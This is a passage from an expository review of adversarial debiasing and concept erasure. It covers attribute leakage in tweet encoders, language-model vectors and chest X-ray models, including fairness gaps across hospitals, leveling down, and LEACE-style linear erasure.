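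Some of the leakage came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten attackers and compared the tweets that at least nine of them classified correctly with those on which they split evenly. The first set contained rarer words, which the encoder had perhaps seen too seldom to learn to neutralize. But most of the leakage came from the recurrent part of the network, which combines the words. When they joined the word vectors of a well-debiased model to the recurrent part of an ordinary one, the attacker reached 67.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for the opposite combination.

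The same gap between adversary and attacker also appears outside text. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions steadily worsened during training, yet a plain logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes afterward.

### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to fix the method by enlarging the adversary from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000, raising its weight in the training objective, and using several adversaries at once. They hoped that adversaries with different random starting points would each attack a different aspect of the representation. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for the best setting of each change.

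| | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mentions task) | Age (mentions task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversary | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger adversary | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Heavier weight | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Several adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

The repairs look slightly better than they are, because each figure is the lowest of several attempts. Even so, no repair was best for all three attributes, and none reduced the attacker's performance to chance. Combining the repairs did not help, nor did using deeper adversaries or periodically resetting the adversary's weights.

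Stronger pressure also made training unstable. Five adversaries gave the best result for race, but accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data. The encoder could not learn the sentiment task at all with ten adversaries, or with a single adversary at five times the usual weight. *BLIND* (2022), which proposes a debiasing method that needs no demographic labels, reports that an early attempt at adversarial training was too unstable to be practical.

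More recent methods also leave some demographic information behind. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found that no method they tried removed it completely. On tabular data, even with the best method, attackers could rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other 52% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

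### Do the attackers find anything general?

A year after the original paper, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned what the attackers had learned. An attacker uses any correlation it can find, including those that exist only in one sample. If a few of the women among 436 users happen to tweet about the same football team, the team's name will help to identify women in that data set but not in others.

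Barrett and colleagues repeated the mentions experiment for gender and age, then applied the attackers to other texts. The attackers were right 53.7% of the time for gender and 53.5% for age on held-out tweets from the original source, written by people who were not in the training set. They scored 50.7% and 52.6% on two new samples of tweets labeled only for gender, and mostly between 48% and 50% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media.

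Attackers trained on the encoder without an adversary did no better on new texts, scoring 50.3% to 51.6%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that this encoder may never have been biased in a way that would affect decisions about new people. They also showed 28 people some of the tweets for which the attackers had identified the author's gender most confidently, and the people could not tell whether a man or a woman had written them.

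These results weaken the original findings on gender and age, but not decisively. One attacker transferred, reaching 55.1% for age on blogs after adversarial training. The 52.6% is hard to interpret. It would be clearly better than chance if the 49,600 sentences were independent, but they came from only 100 authors. More importantly, the test measures whether a rule learned from one set of texts works on another. Someone with labeled blogs could train a new attacker on them, which Barrett and colleagues did not try.

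Their objection is much weaker for race, which they did not test. Elazar and Goldberg had encoded another 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, and on these the attacker for sentiment and race reached 59.7%, higher than the original 56.0%. The race corpus covers 2.8 million users, so the habits of a few authors probably don't explain the result. But its race labels depend partly on the words in the tweets, which makes them unusually easy to recover from text. The result is therefore good evidence that dialect can still be recovered after the adversary is fooled, but weaker evidence about race in texts where dialect is less marked.

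Barrett and colleagues describe their results as "orthogonal" to the 2018 paper's main claim that adversarial training does not always remove bias. An engineer who wants to know whether leakage matters in use should follow their advice and test attackers on new samples from the population the model will serve.

### When the attribute nearly determines the label

Adversarial training is easier on balanced data, because the encoder can in principle discard race without losing any information about sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg therefore built a second sentiment dataset in which one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and the other wrote 80% of the negative ones. A model could get 80% of these sentiment labels right from the author's race alone.

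Without an adversary, task accuracy rose to 79.5% and leakage to 73.5%. The attacker trained on balanced tweets, so it could not succeed by detecting sentiment alone. The standard adversary cut leakage to 60.6%, with task accuracy at 76.8%. Five adversaries cut leakage to 58.6%, but task accuracy fell to 71.5%. Larger adversaries left more leakage, between 63.8% and 69.4%.

A theorem describes what happens as the link gets stronger still. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved that for any representation *Z*, outcome *Y* and protected attribute *A*,

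*I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *A*) + *H*(*Y* | *A*).

Here *I*(*Z*; *Y*) is the information the representation contains about the outcome, *I*(*Z*; *A*) is the information it contains about the attribute, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the attribute is known. All three can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The inequality takes two steps to prove. First, *Z* cannot contain more information about *Y* alone than about *Y* and *A* together. Second, the information about both equals *I*(*Z*; *A*) plus whatever *Z* adds about *Y* once *A* is known, and that added information cannot exceed *H*(*Y* | *A*), the uncertainty about *Y* that remains given *A*.

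If an adversary removes the attribute completely, *I*(*Z*; *A*) is zero and the representation can hold at most *H*(*Y* | *A*) bits about the outcome. For the balanced tweets, this limit is one bit, so the theorem imposes no restriction. For the 80–20 tweets, the limit is 0.72 bits, and with a 95–5 split it would be 0.29. If every positive tweet came from one group and every negative tweet from the other, the limit would be zero, and removing race would also remove all information about sentiment.

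The theorem does not explain the leakage in the tweet experiments. Even at 80–20, it permits 0.72 bits of information about sentiment, far more than the roughly 0.2 bits in predictions that are 77% accurate. The training method failed, and a better one might have succeeded.

No method can succeed when the link is stronger. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own color, then tested them on randomly colored digits. Earlier studies had let each digit's color vary enough for debiasing to help. When Li and colleagues reduced that variation, every method they tried reached a breaking point beyond which it did no better than ordinary training.

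They found the same with photographs. When the training set contained only blond women and men who were not blond, an ordinary classifier recognized blond hair in 34% of the test images that broke this pattern, and no debiasing method effectively removed the information about sex. Li and colleagues warn that small data sets are especially at risk. In one set of brain scans for diagnosing HIV, the patients were much older than the healthy subjects, so hiding age would also hide much of what distinguishes the two groups. Adding scans of young patients and old healthy people would help separate the effects of HIV from those of age, which a stronger adversary could not do.

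### Training an adversary with few labels

Most adversarial methods need examples labeled with both the task label and the protected attribute, but few people state their race or gender online. *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) removed this requirement by training the predictor and the adversary on different examples. On 100,000 tweets from the same race corpus, race labels for 10% of the tweets worked about as well as labels for all of them. With 1%, debiasing still worked but reduced accuracy more. In a hate-speech task with age as the protected attribute, labels for 0.1% of the tweets, or about 30, were nearly enough.

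They also used race labels from the hate-speech data to debias the sentiment model. Some of the resulting models roughly halved the gap in true positive rates with little loss of accuracy, but the trade-off was worse than with 1% of labels from the sentiment data.

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) uses no protected labels. At each layer of a language model such as BERT, a small detector is trained to predict, without access to the task label, whether the model will classify a text correctly. If it can, the text probably contains a superficial cue that the model relies on. Adversaries at every layer then train the model to make such texts, along with those it misclassifies, indistinguishable from the rest. On the tweets, this reduced a measure of the gap in true positive rates by 10.6% and accuracy by 0.5%.

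Both papers measure success by the model's decisions, and neither tests whether an attacker could still recover race from the representations. They are therefore evidence that a simple adversary can make decisions fairer, but not that it can hide race.

### What the outputs reveal

An outsider who queries a model usually sees only its predictions, and these are much easier to clean. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, proved that an attacker who sees only yes-or-no decisions can achieve an accuracy of at most

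½ × (1 + selection gap),

where accuracy is the average of the shares of each group that the attacker identifies correctly. In the 2018 census test, the ordinary model's selection gap of 17 points would let an attacker guess sex correctly 59% of the time. The model debiased for equalized odds still had a gap of 10 points, which allows 55%. Only demographic parity reduces the attacker to chance.

A model's scores can reveal more than its decisions do. On census data, an attack on an ordinary model's scores identified sex 68% of the time and race 61%. Aalmoes and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing on the output brought both rates close to 50% and did the same on medical records, although the models became significantly less accurate.

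The contrast with the tweets may arise partly because an adversary on the output receives only one number, whereas the tweet encoder produced 300, which could carry information that its adversary failed to detect.

### Tests on language models

Companies that use large language models often store the models' internal vectors for search or monitoring, sometimes under looser access rules than the original documents. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an adversary could make such vectors safe. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize hospital stays, with an adversary that tried to predict the patient's recorded race from the vector for the last word of the input. Attackers then chose among five racial categories, so chance accuracy was 20%.

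On that vector, a linear attacker scored 20.3% and a nonlinear one 20.6%, indistinguishable from guessing. There had been little to remove, since the attackers scored only 23.0% and 21.9% on a model trained without the adversary's pressure. But attackers still predicted race correctly 27% to 32% of the time from a vector that averaged over all the words of the input. When Liu and colleagues applied the adversary to the averaged vector instead, the best result was still 30.8%.

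The success was also temporary. The nonlinear attacker was at chance after 1,200 training steps but back at 22.8% after 2,000. Raising the adversary's weight made the summaries much worse without lowering leakage at the end of training. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend saving the model at intervals and choosing a version by testing the exact vector the company will store.

Here, the outputs leaked more about race than the vector that the adversary had targeted did. An attacker identified race 29.9% of the time from the generated summaries and 29.8% of the time from the reference summaries in the hospital records. A summary contains much more information than a yes-or-no decision, and some of what makes it useful may be correlated with race.

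For job applications, deleting obvious clues from the text can do more to hide gender than an adversary. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used nine language models to turn 24,000 synthetic résumés into vectors. A classifier identified gender from the original biographies at least 96.9% of the time. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, it was still correct 74.5% to 80.2% of the time.

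They then trained models to reproduce hiring scores that were deliberately biased by gender. For all nine language models, using an adversary with the original biographies narrowed the gap between well-qualified men's and women's chances of reaching the top 100. With RoBERTa, the gap fell from 55 points to 21. But deleting the gendered words without an adversary reduced it to 13 points, and then adding an adversary raised it to 25. Across the nine models, adding an adversary after deleting those words sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

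Other researchers try to reduce bias without hiding the attribute. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, located internal features of Gemma-2-9B that contributed to stereotypes and switched them off. This weakened the model's associations between professions and race or gender without making it worse at recognizing the demographic associations of names. But switching off the features that seemed most responsible for stereotypes about education increased the bias overall.

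## Chest X-ray diagnosis: whether fairness holds at a new hospital

Elazar and Goldberg measured how much information about race stays in a representation, but not whether that information makes anyone's results worse. Researchers can study both with chest X-rays. Hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam have released large collections of X-rays labeled with diagnoses, so a researcher can train a model on one hospital's images and count its errors on another's.

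### Race in an X-ray

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) found in *Reading Race* that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot reliably do. (The 2022 journal version lists Judy Gichoya first.) They trained networks on three American collections to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that the network ranks a random Black patient above a random patient of another race. The networks scored 0.95 to 0.99, where chance is 0.50, and still scored 0.96 to 0.98 on images from hospitals they had not trained on.

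The researchers found no obvious cue that explained how the networks recognized race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses alone predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. The networks still predicted race with an AUC of 0.94 or higher after the researchers removed information about bone density from the images. They could also recognize race in cropped and noisy images, so editing the X-rays can't solve the problem.

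Networks pick up information about race even when nobody trains them to. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network they had trained only to detect disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86.

A network that can recognize race can use it as a shortcut, a correlation that holds in the training data but has no clinical basis. Suppose 50% of one group's X-rays at a hospital show an enlarged heart, compared with 20% of another group's. When an image is ambiguous, the network will be right more often if it leans toward "enlarged" for the first group and "normal" for the second. It will then miss more of the enlarged hearts in the second group. At a new hospital where the condition is equally common in both groups, it will keep leaning the same way, even though race no longer helps predict the condition.

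The attacker's success doesn't prove that race affects the diagnosis. A representation could contain one number for heart size and another for race, so that the attacker identifies race perfectly while the final layer computes the diagnosis from heart size alone. Banerjee and colleagues write that recognizing race is not itself the important issue. They worry that if using race led a model to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice.

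### Six collections and 3,456 models

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024), Gichoya and four colleagues went on to test whether diagnostic models take such shortcuts. They trained models mainly on the Boston collection and tested them on five others. The collections differ greatly in their patients and in how often each label occurs.

| Collection | Location | Images | Aged 80 or over | No finding | Collapsed lung |
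|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15% | 40% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16% | 10% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 1% | 54% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 1% | | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 23% | 35% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5% | 41% | 0.7% |

Each model predicted yes or no for one of four labels: no finding, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The protected attribute was age, race, sex, or sex and race combined.

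The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives. One draws more training examples from small groups, another focuses on the group for which the model currently performs worst, and a third averages the model's weights over the course of training. The other two use adversaries. In DANN, which grew out of Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal, the adversary receives the representation but not the diagnosis, so complete success would mean independence. CDANN, the conditional version, also takes the diagnosis into account and would achieve separation if it fully succeeded. The researchers trained 3,456 models, covering four tasks, four attributes, six methods, 12 settings for each and three random seeds.

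Yang and colleagues mainly measured underdiagnosis, which means labeling a sick patient as healthy. This error is a false negative for the three diseases but a false positive for "no finding", where the positive label means healthy. Their fairness gap is the difference in this one error rate between two groups, such as patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40, so their criterion is equal opportunity.

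### Closing the gap in Boston

With ordinary training, the gaps between age groups in Boston were as large as 30 percentage points. For enlarged hearts, the ordinary models had a gap of about 20 points. Several methods, including DANN, closed that gap while keeping a similar AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Yang and colleagues found much the same for other diseases and attributes, and in images of skin and eyes.

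Closing the gap made the models worse in ways that AUC doesn't measure. In predicting "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration error, the average distance between the predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true. The correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age. This is another instance of the conflict between separation and sufficiency. If a score of 30% means a real risk of 30% for young patients and 45% for old ones, a doctor who treats everyone above the same score will undertreat the old patients. Models with smaller error-rate gaps also scored worse on two measures of how well they find positive cases without raising false alarms.

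The researchers measured how strongly each model encodes an attribute by testing how well a logistic regression could predict it from the model's representations. Models that encoded more demographic information also had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race in models detecting fluid, and 0.59 for sex in models detecting a collapsed lung.

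This is better evidence of shortcuts than an attacker's success alone, but it is a correlation across models. Some training methods reduce both the encoding and the gap, but they could reduce the gap for some other reason. Age is especially difficult because older people have more heart disease, so a network that recognizes an enlarged heart has learned something about age. Yang and colleagues accept that some attributes have a causal role, as sex does in breast cancer, and that a model should then rely on the attribute as much as the true effect warrants.

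### Moving to another hospital

Models that ranked patients well in Boston also ranked them well elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. The researchers correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps at the other hospitals for each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for gaps between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for gaps between combined sex and race groups in detecting a collapsed lung, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 and below 0.5 in three more.

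One model shows how a gap can appear. It was an ordinary network, trained at Stanford to predict "no finding", and at Stanford it missed illness about equally often in women and men. In Boston, it missed illness 3.9 points more often in women than it had at Stanford, but only 0.8 points more often in men. In general,

new gap = old gap + (change in one group's error rate − change in the other's).

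The old gap was 0.1 points, so the new one was 3.2.

A change in how common a disease is cannot by itself make equal error rates unequal, because each rate is calculated only among people who have the disease or only among people who don't. Something else must change for those people, such as the scanner, the way doctors record diagnoses, or the mix of illnesses. Suppose a model misses 5% of obvious illnesses and 30% of subtle ones. At a hospital where 20% of sick women and 20% of sick men have subtle illnesses, it misses 10% of each group. At a new hospital where the share is 40% for women and still 20% for men, it misses 15% of sick women and 10% of sick men.

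A hospital that buys a model usually can't know in advance how it will perform on its own patients. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a measurement at the original hospital that would predict fairness elsewhere. They compared eight rules for choosing a model across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN left the smallest average gap at new hospitals.

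DANN did best even though its adversary ignores the diagnosis and the researchers measured error rates. A model with no information about a patient's group cannot carry one hospital's correlation between group and disease to another. An adversary that conditions on the diagnosis can let a model keep whatever the diagnosis reveals about the group, which differs between hospitals.

The evidence for this advice is weaker than it appears from the published statistics. Yang and colleagues report *p*-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on 42 cases could not produce. The test evidently compared 1,000 random resamples of those cases, and with enough resamples almost any difference will produce a very small *p*-value. The 42 cases also share models and patients, so they are not independent. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the study's findings on racial fairness at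 a new hospital come from two American institutions.

Accuracy can also drop at a new hospital. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at outside hospitals, although most still caught more than 85% of the sick. Training on data from several centers helped. Yang and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require outside testing of clinical AI, and they recommend that hospitals keep monitoring each group's error rates after they start using a model.

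### COVID-19 screening in four hospital trusts

An earlier British study tested an adversary at several hospitals, using blood tests and vital signs instead of images. In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) aimed to identify COVID-19 quickly in emergency departments. They trained a network on 114,957 Oxford patients from before the pandemic and 701 with confirmed COVID-19 from the first wave. They used equalized odds as the fairness criterion, as in the 2018 census test, but their adversary predicted which of several ethnic categories a patient belonged to.

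They also changed the predictor's loss to

*L*ₚ + *L*ₚ/*L*ₐ − α*L*ₐ.

The middle term is large when the adversary predicts well and shrinks as its predictions get worse. It is meant to push the model in the right direction early in training.

There are more than two ethnic groups, so the researchers reported the standard deviation of each rate across groups instead of a single gap. The table gives these standard deviations in percentage points, first without the adversary and then with it. The Oxford test patients came from the second wave.

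| Hospital trust | Patients | Spread in true positive rates | Spread in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 | 3.87, 2.24 | 5.74, 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 4.90, 4.80 | 3.61, 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 9.85, 9.75 | 5.10, 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 9.64, 9.54 | 10.39, 9.70 |

Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy, lowering AUC by at most 0.010. But the spread in true positive rates fell by 42% in Oxford and by only 1% or 2% everywhere else. Jenny Yang and her colleagues conclude that adversarial training demonstrably improved fairness, which overstates the results outside Oxford.

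The true positive rates are also unreliable for small groups. Bedfordshire's data include 36 Black patients, of whom perhaps four had COVID-19, so detecting one more case would raise that group's rate by about 25 percentage points. False positive rates are calculated from far more patients, so the improvement in Birmingham is more believable, though it was the only large one outside Oxford.

In a second experiment, the researchers treated the hospital as the protected attribute and trained on patients from all four trusts. The spread in true positive rates across hospitals fell from 2.00 to 1.73 points, and the spread in false positive rates fell from 5.29 to 4.80. They tested the model only on other patients from the same four trusts, so the results don't show whether this training would help at a new hospital.

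The cut-off was also a problem. Jenny Yang and colleagues chose it so that the model would catch 90% of cases during development. Across the four trusts, the same procedure correctly cleared 63% to 82% of patients without COVID-19. Yang and colleagues suggest that each hospital might set its own cut-off.

### When every group does worse

A gap can also shrink because the model has become worse for the better-served group, which is called leveling down. This happened to high-earning men in the census test. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that fairness methods made results worse for both groups.

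The networks were trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to recognize 13 characteristics such as eyeglasses and smiling. The groups were people whom annotators had labeled male or not male. The table gives average true positive rates before and after each method was applied.

| Method | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on unequal true positive rates | 73.9%, 56.1% | 61.3%, 52.3% | 12.5, 3.8 points |
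| Adversary | 72.3%, 59.6% | 57.1%, 40.7% | 15.2, 18.9 points |
| Giving examples from some groups more weight | 72.3%, 67.4% | 57.1%, 59.7% | 15.2, 7.7 points |
| Separate final layer for each group | 72.3%, 75.6% | 57.1%, 66.1% | 15.2, 9.6 points |

The penalty narrowed the gap between the groups, but the network would now find 90 fewer of every 1,000 people in the worse-served group who had a given characteristic. Reporting only the gap would hide this loss. The adversary did worse because it lowered the detection rate in both groups and widened the gap.

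The last two methods did help the worse-served group by this measure, though the group's overall accuracy fell slightly. Zietlow and colleagues prefer to judge by that accuracy, partly because a model can raise its true positive rate just by labeling more people positive. They report that only their own method, which generates synthetic faces for training, improved the group's accuracy, from 90.1% to 90.4%. But it also widened the gap in true positive rates from 12.5 to 14.3 points, so whether it made the model fairer depends on the measure used.

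Their explanation concerns the size of the networks. A group's error rate on new images has three parts: noise in the labels, bias (the model's inability to fit the data), and variance (the extra error that comes from having learned from one limited sample). A small model makes many mistakes even on its training data, and a fairness penalty can shift those mistakes from one group to another. A large image network fits its training data almost perfectly. Noise and bias nearly vanish, and the gap on new images is approximately

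|*V*₁ − *V*₂|,

the difference between the groups' variances. During training, the error rates are close to zero in both groups, so the penalty has nothing to redistribute. It can still reduce the gap on new images by making the network worse in general, because a network that guesses at random has equal error rates.

The same difficulty affects an adversary for equalized odds that receives the final prediction. If the predictions match the training labels, they give the adversary no information beyond the labels. An adversary attached to the representation still has information to remove, but the CelebA results show that removing it doesn't necessarily help anyone. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the error rate of the worst-served group and collecting more data on that group.

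The Boston X-ray models seem to have avoided the worst of the leveling down. Yuzhe Yang's team closed their fairness gaps with little loss of AUC, even in the worst-served group. But AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, and a model that ranks them well can still miss more sick patients at the cut-off a hospital uses. The team also warns that enforcing equalized odds often causes leveling down.

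### Equal rates or minimum rates?

Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. If an engineer equalizes the rates by lowering the first to 80%, 100 more people go undiagnosed for every 1,000 with cancer in that group, and nobody in the second group is better off. In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell objected that fairness research permits this too easily. As *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) explains, they propose "leveling up" instead, which means requiring a minimum rate for every group. A hospital could require a model to find at least 85% of cancers in each group and still allow it to find 95% in one of them.

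Minimum rates also ease the conflict between the criteria. The model in the example with 1,000 people per group had unequal predictive values, but it would meet minimums of 70% for true positive rates and 60% for predictive values in both groups.

One objection to leveling up is that it doesn't settle which measure should have a minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* points out that it could be the selection rate, the true positive rate or something else, just as a demand for equality leaves open what should be equal. A hospital could meet a minimum true positive rate by telling every patient they might have cancer, so it would also have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

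Another reply to the leveling-down objection keeps equality as a goal but sets a baseline for each group, below which that group's results may not fall. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives this reply and traces the objection to the philosopher Derek Parfit, among others. If the baselines are the current 90% and 80%, the gap can narrow only if more cancers are found in the second group. If no available model can do that, the gap remains.

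Defenders of equality can also deny that it requires leveling down. They may hold that a hospital must weigh equality against other values, such as patients' health, or that inequality is wrong because of the injustice that produced it. On the second view, if a gap exists because a hospital collected too little data on Black patients, the gap is a wrong done to them, and making the model worse for white patients doesn't repair it.

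The objection is strongest for diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient takes nothing away from another. It is weaker when a model distributes something scarce. If a hospital uses a model to fill 100 places in a treatment program, a lower selection rate for one group frees places for the other, and the patients who get those places may benefit as much as the patients they replace would have.

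## Shared X-ray representations: removing an attribute overall or within each diagnosis

Hospitals that pool data for research increasingly share representations instead of X-rays. A foundation model, a large general-purpose network that many projects reuse, turns each image into several hundred numbers. These take up less space than the image, and a recipient can train a diagnostic model on them with little compute. The recipient can also train an attacker model on them to infer information the hospital did not mean to share.

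### From adversaries to finished representations

An adversary is little help here because it works during training, and the hospital usually has a network that someone else has already trained. Concept erasure edits the finished representation so that an attacker can no longer read a chosen attribute from it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) turned to erasure in *Null It Out* because adversaries are hard to train and often leave the attribute readable, as they did with the tweets. Adversaries also need a main task to train on, which a general-purpose representation may not have.

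The method removes the information a linear classifier can use to predict an attribute. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results, so for a yes-or-no attribute it relies on a single direction in the space of representations. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction it relied on, and repeats. In a test on word representations, a linear classifier at first perfectly separated words with male and female associations. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network was still 85.0% accurate.

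Ravfogel and colleagues also noticed that gender might be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among those of nurses. They therefore trained each classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

### LEACE makes the group averages equal

Deleting dozens of directions also deletes useful information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated rounds with a single formula. They proved that no linear model can predict the group better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average representation.

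Equal averages are enough because the usual losses are convex, so a linear model's average loss on a group is at least as high as it would be if every member had the group's average representation. If the groups share one average, a linear model can therefore do no better than giving everyone the same guess. If the averages differ, it can improve on that guess by adjusting it slightly according to where each representation lies along the difference between the averages.

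Write *μ* for the overall average representation, *d* for the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. LEACE changes each representation *x* to

*x* − *d* × [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*].

The fraction measures how far *x* leans toward one group, and LEACE subtracts that fraction of the difference between the group averages from *x*. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and the groups differ on average only in the first. LEACE then replaces the first number with the best linear estimate of it from the second. Setting the first number to a constant would also equalize the group averages, but it would change the representations more. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit that equalizes the group averages changes the representations less, on average, than LEACE.

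They tested it by erasing gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap grew to 15.8 points. Recipients who train their own models will probably get results closer to those after refitting.

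Equal averages are also a weak form of independence. As the earlier linear-adversary example showed, two groups can have the same average score and still be easy for a nonlinear attacker to tell apart.

### A collapsed lung and a chest tube

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain air from around the lung. A tube reveals a patient's treatment, and although it is not a protected attribute like race or sex, its link with the diagnosis creates the same statistical problem. The attacker might be a participating hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes and uses their records to identify other patients who had them.

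| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 |

A collapsed lung is present in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of the rest, so the diagnosis alone provides a lot of information about whether an image shows a tube.

He and colleagues measure this with AUROC, another name for the AUC of the earlier X-ray studies. Here it is the chance that an attacker ranks a random image with a tube above one without, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. An attacker who simply scores every collapsed lung 1 and every other image 0 gets

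½ + ½ × (0.88 − 0.11),

which comes to 0.886 with unrounded shares. Anyone who may diagnose the patients can do roughly this well, so the hospital cannot prevent it without spoiling the diagnosis. What it can hope to prevent is conditional leakage, which is whatever the representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. To measure that, the researchers tell the attacker the true diagnosis and compare only images that share it.

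### Why the two kinds of removal conflict

LEACE makes the average representation of images with a tube equal to that of images without one, over the whole collection. A hospital could instead equalize these averages within each diagnosis, separately for collapsed lungs and for the other images. He et al. proved that no representation can do both if the rate of collapsed lungs differs between tube and no-tube images and some linear score still has a different average for each diagnosis.

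Suppose a linear score averages 10 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for other images, whether or not a tube is present. The score meets the within-diagnosis condition. But images with a tube average 8.8, because 88% of them show a collapsed lung, while images without a tube average 1.1, because only 11% do. The difference of 7.7 is the gap in base rates (0.77) multiplied by the difference in average score between the diagnoses (10). It disappears only if the base rates are equal or both diagnoses have the same average score.

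Meeting the overall condition requires changing the scores. Lowering the score of every tube image by 7.7 brings both averages to 1.1. Images showing a collapsed lung and a tube now average 2.3, barely above the 0 for images with neither, so a model will miss many of these collapsed lungs. Within each diagnosis, tube images now score 7.7 points lower than the others, so the edit has introduced leakage there.

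Removing an attribute overall corresponds to independence, and removing it within each diagnosis corresponds to separation. The two goals conflict as those criteria do, but here the conflict concerns only averages.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that equalizes the overall averages while preserving the representation's covariance with the task label. They report better accuracy on biographies when profession and gender are strongly correlated. But if base rates differ, the proof means that SPLINCE must still leave conditional leakage. In experiments by He and colleagues, linear models retrained on SPLINCE's output performed within 0.009 of those retrained on LEACE's, because both methods delete the same direction. Any advantage therefore depends on how the recipient trains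 the final classifier.

The variant that He and colleagues propose applies LEACE's formula to the differences within each diagnosis and deletes at most two directions, one for each diagnosis. It does not remove the attribute overall. The hospital needs both attribute and diagnosis labels to calculate the edit, but it can then apply the same edit to every image without knowing the diagnosis.

### What attackers could still read

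The main experiment used RAD-DINO, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays that turns each image into 768 numbers. The table gives AUROC on patients whose images were not used to calculate the edit or train the models. The "best attacker" is either a linear model or a neural network, whichever did better on separate validation data.

| | Original | LEACE | Within-diagnosis version |
|---|---|---|---|
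| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, best attacker, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, best attacker, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, linear attacker, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

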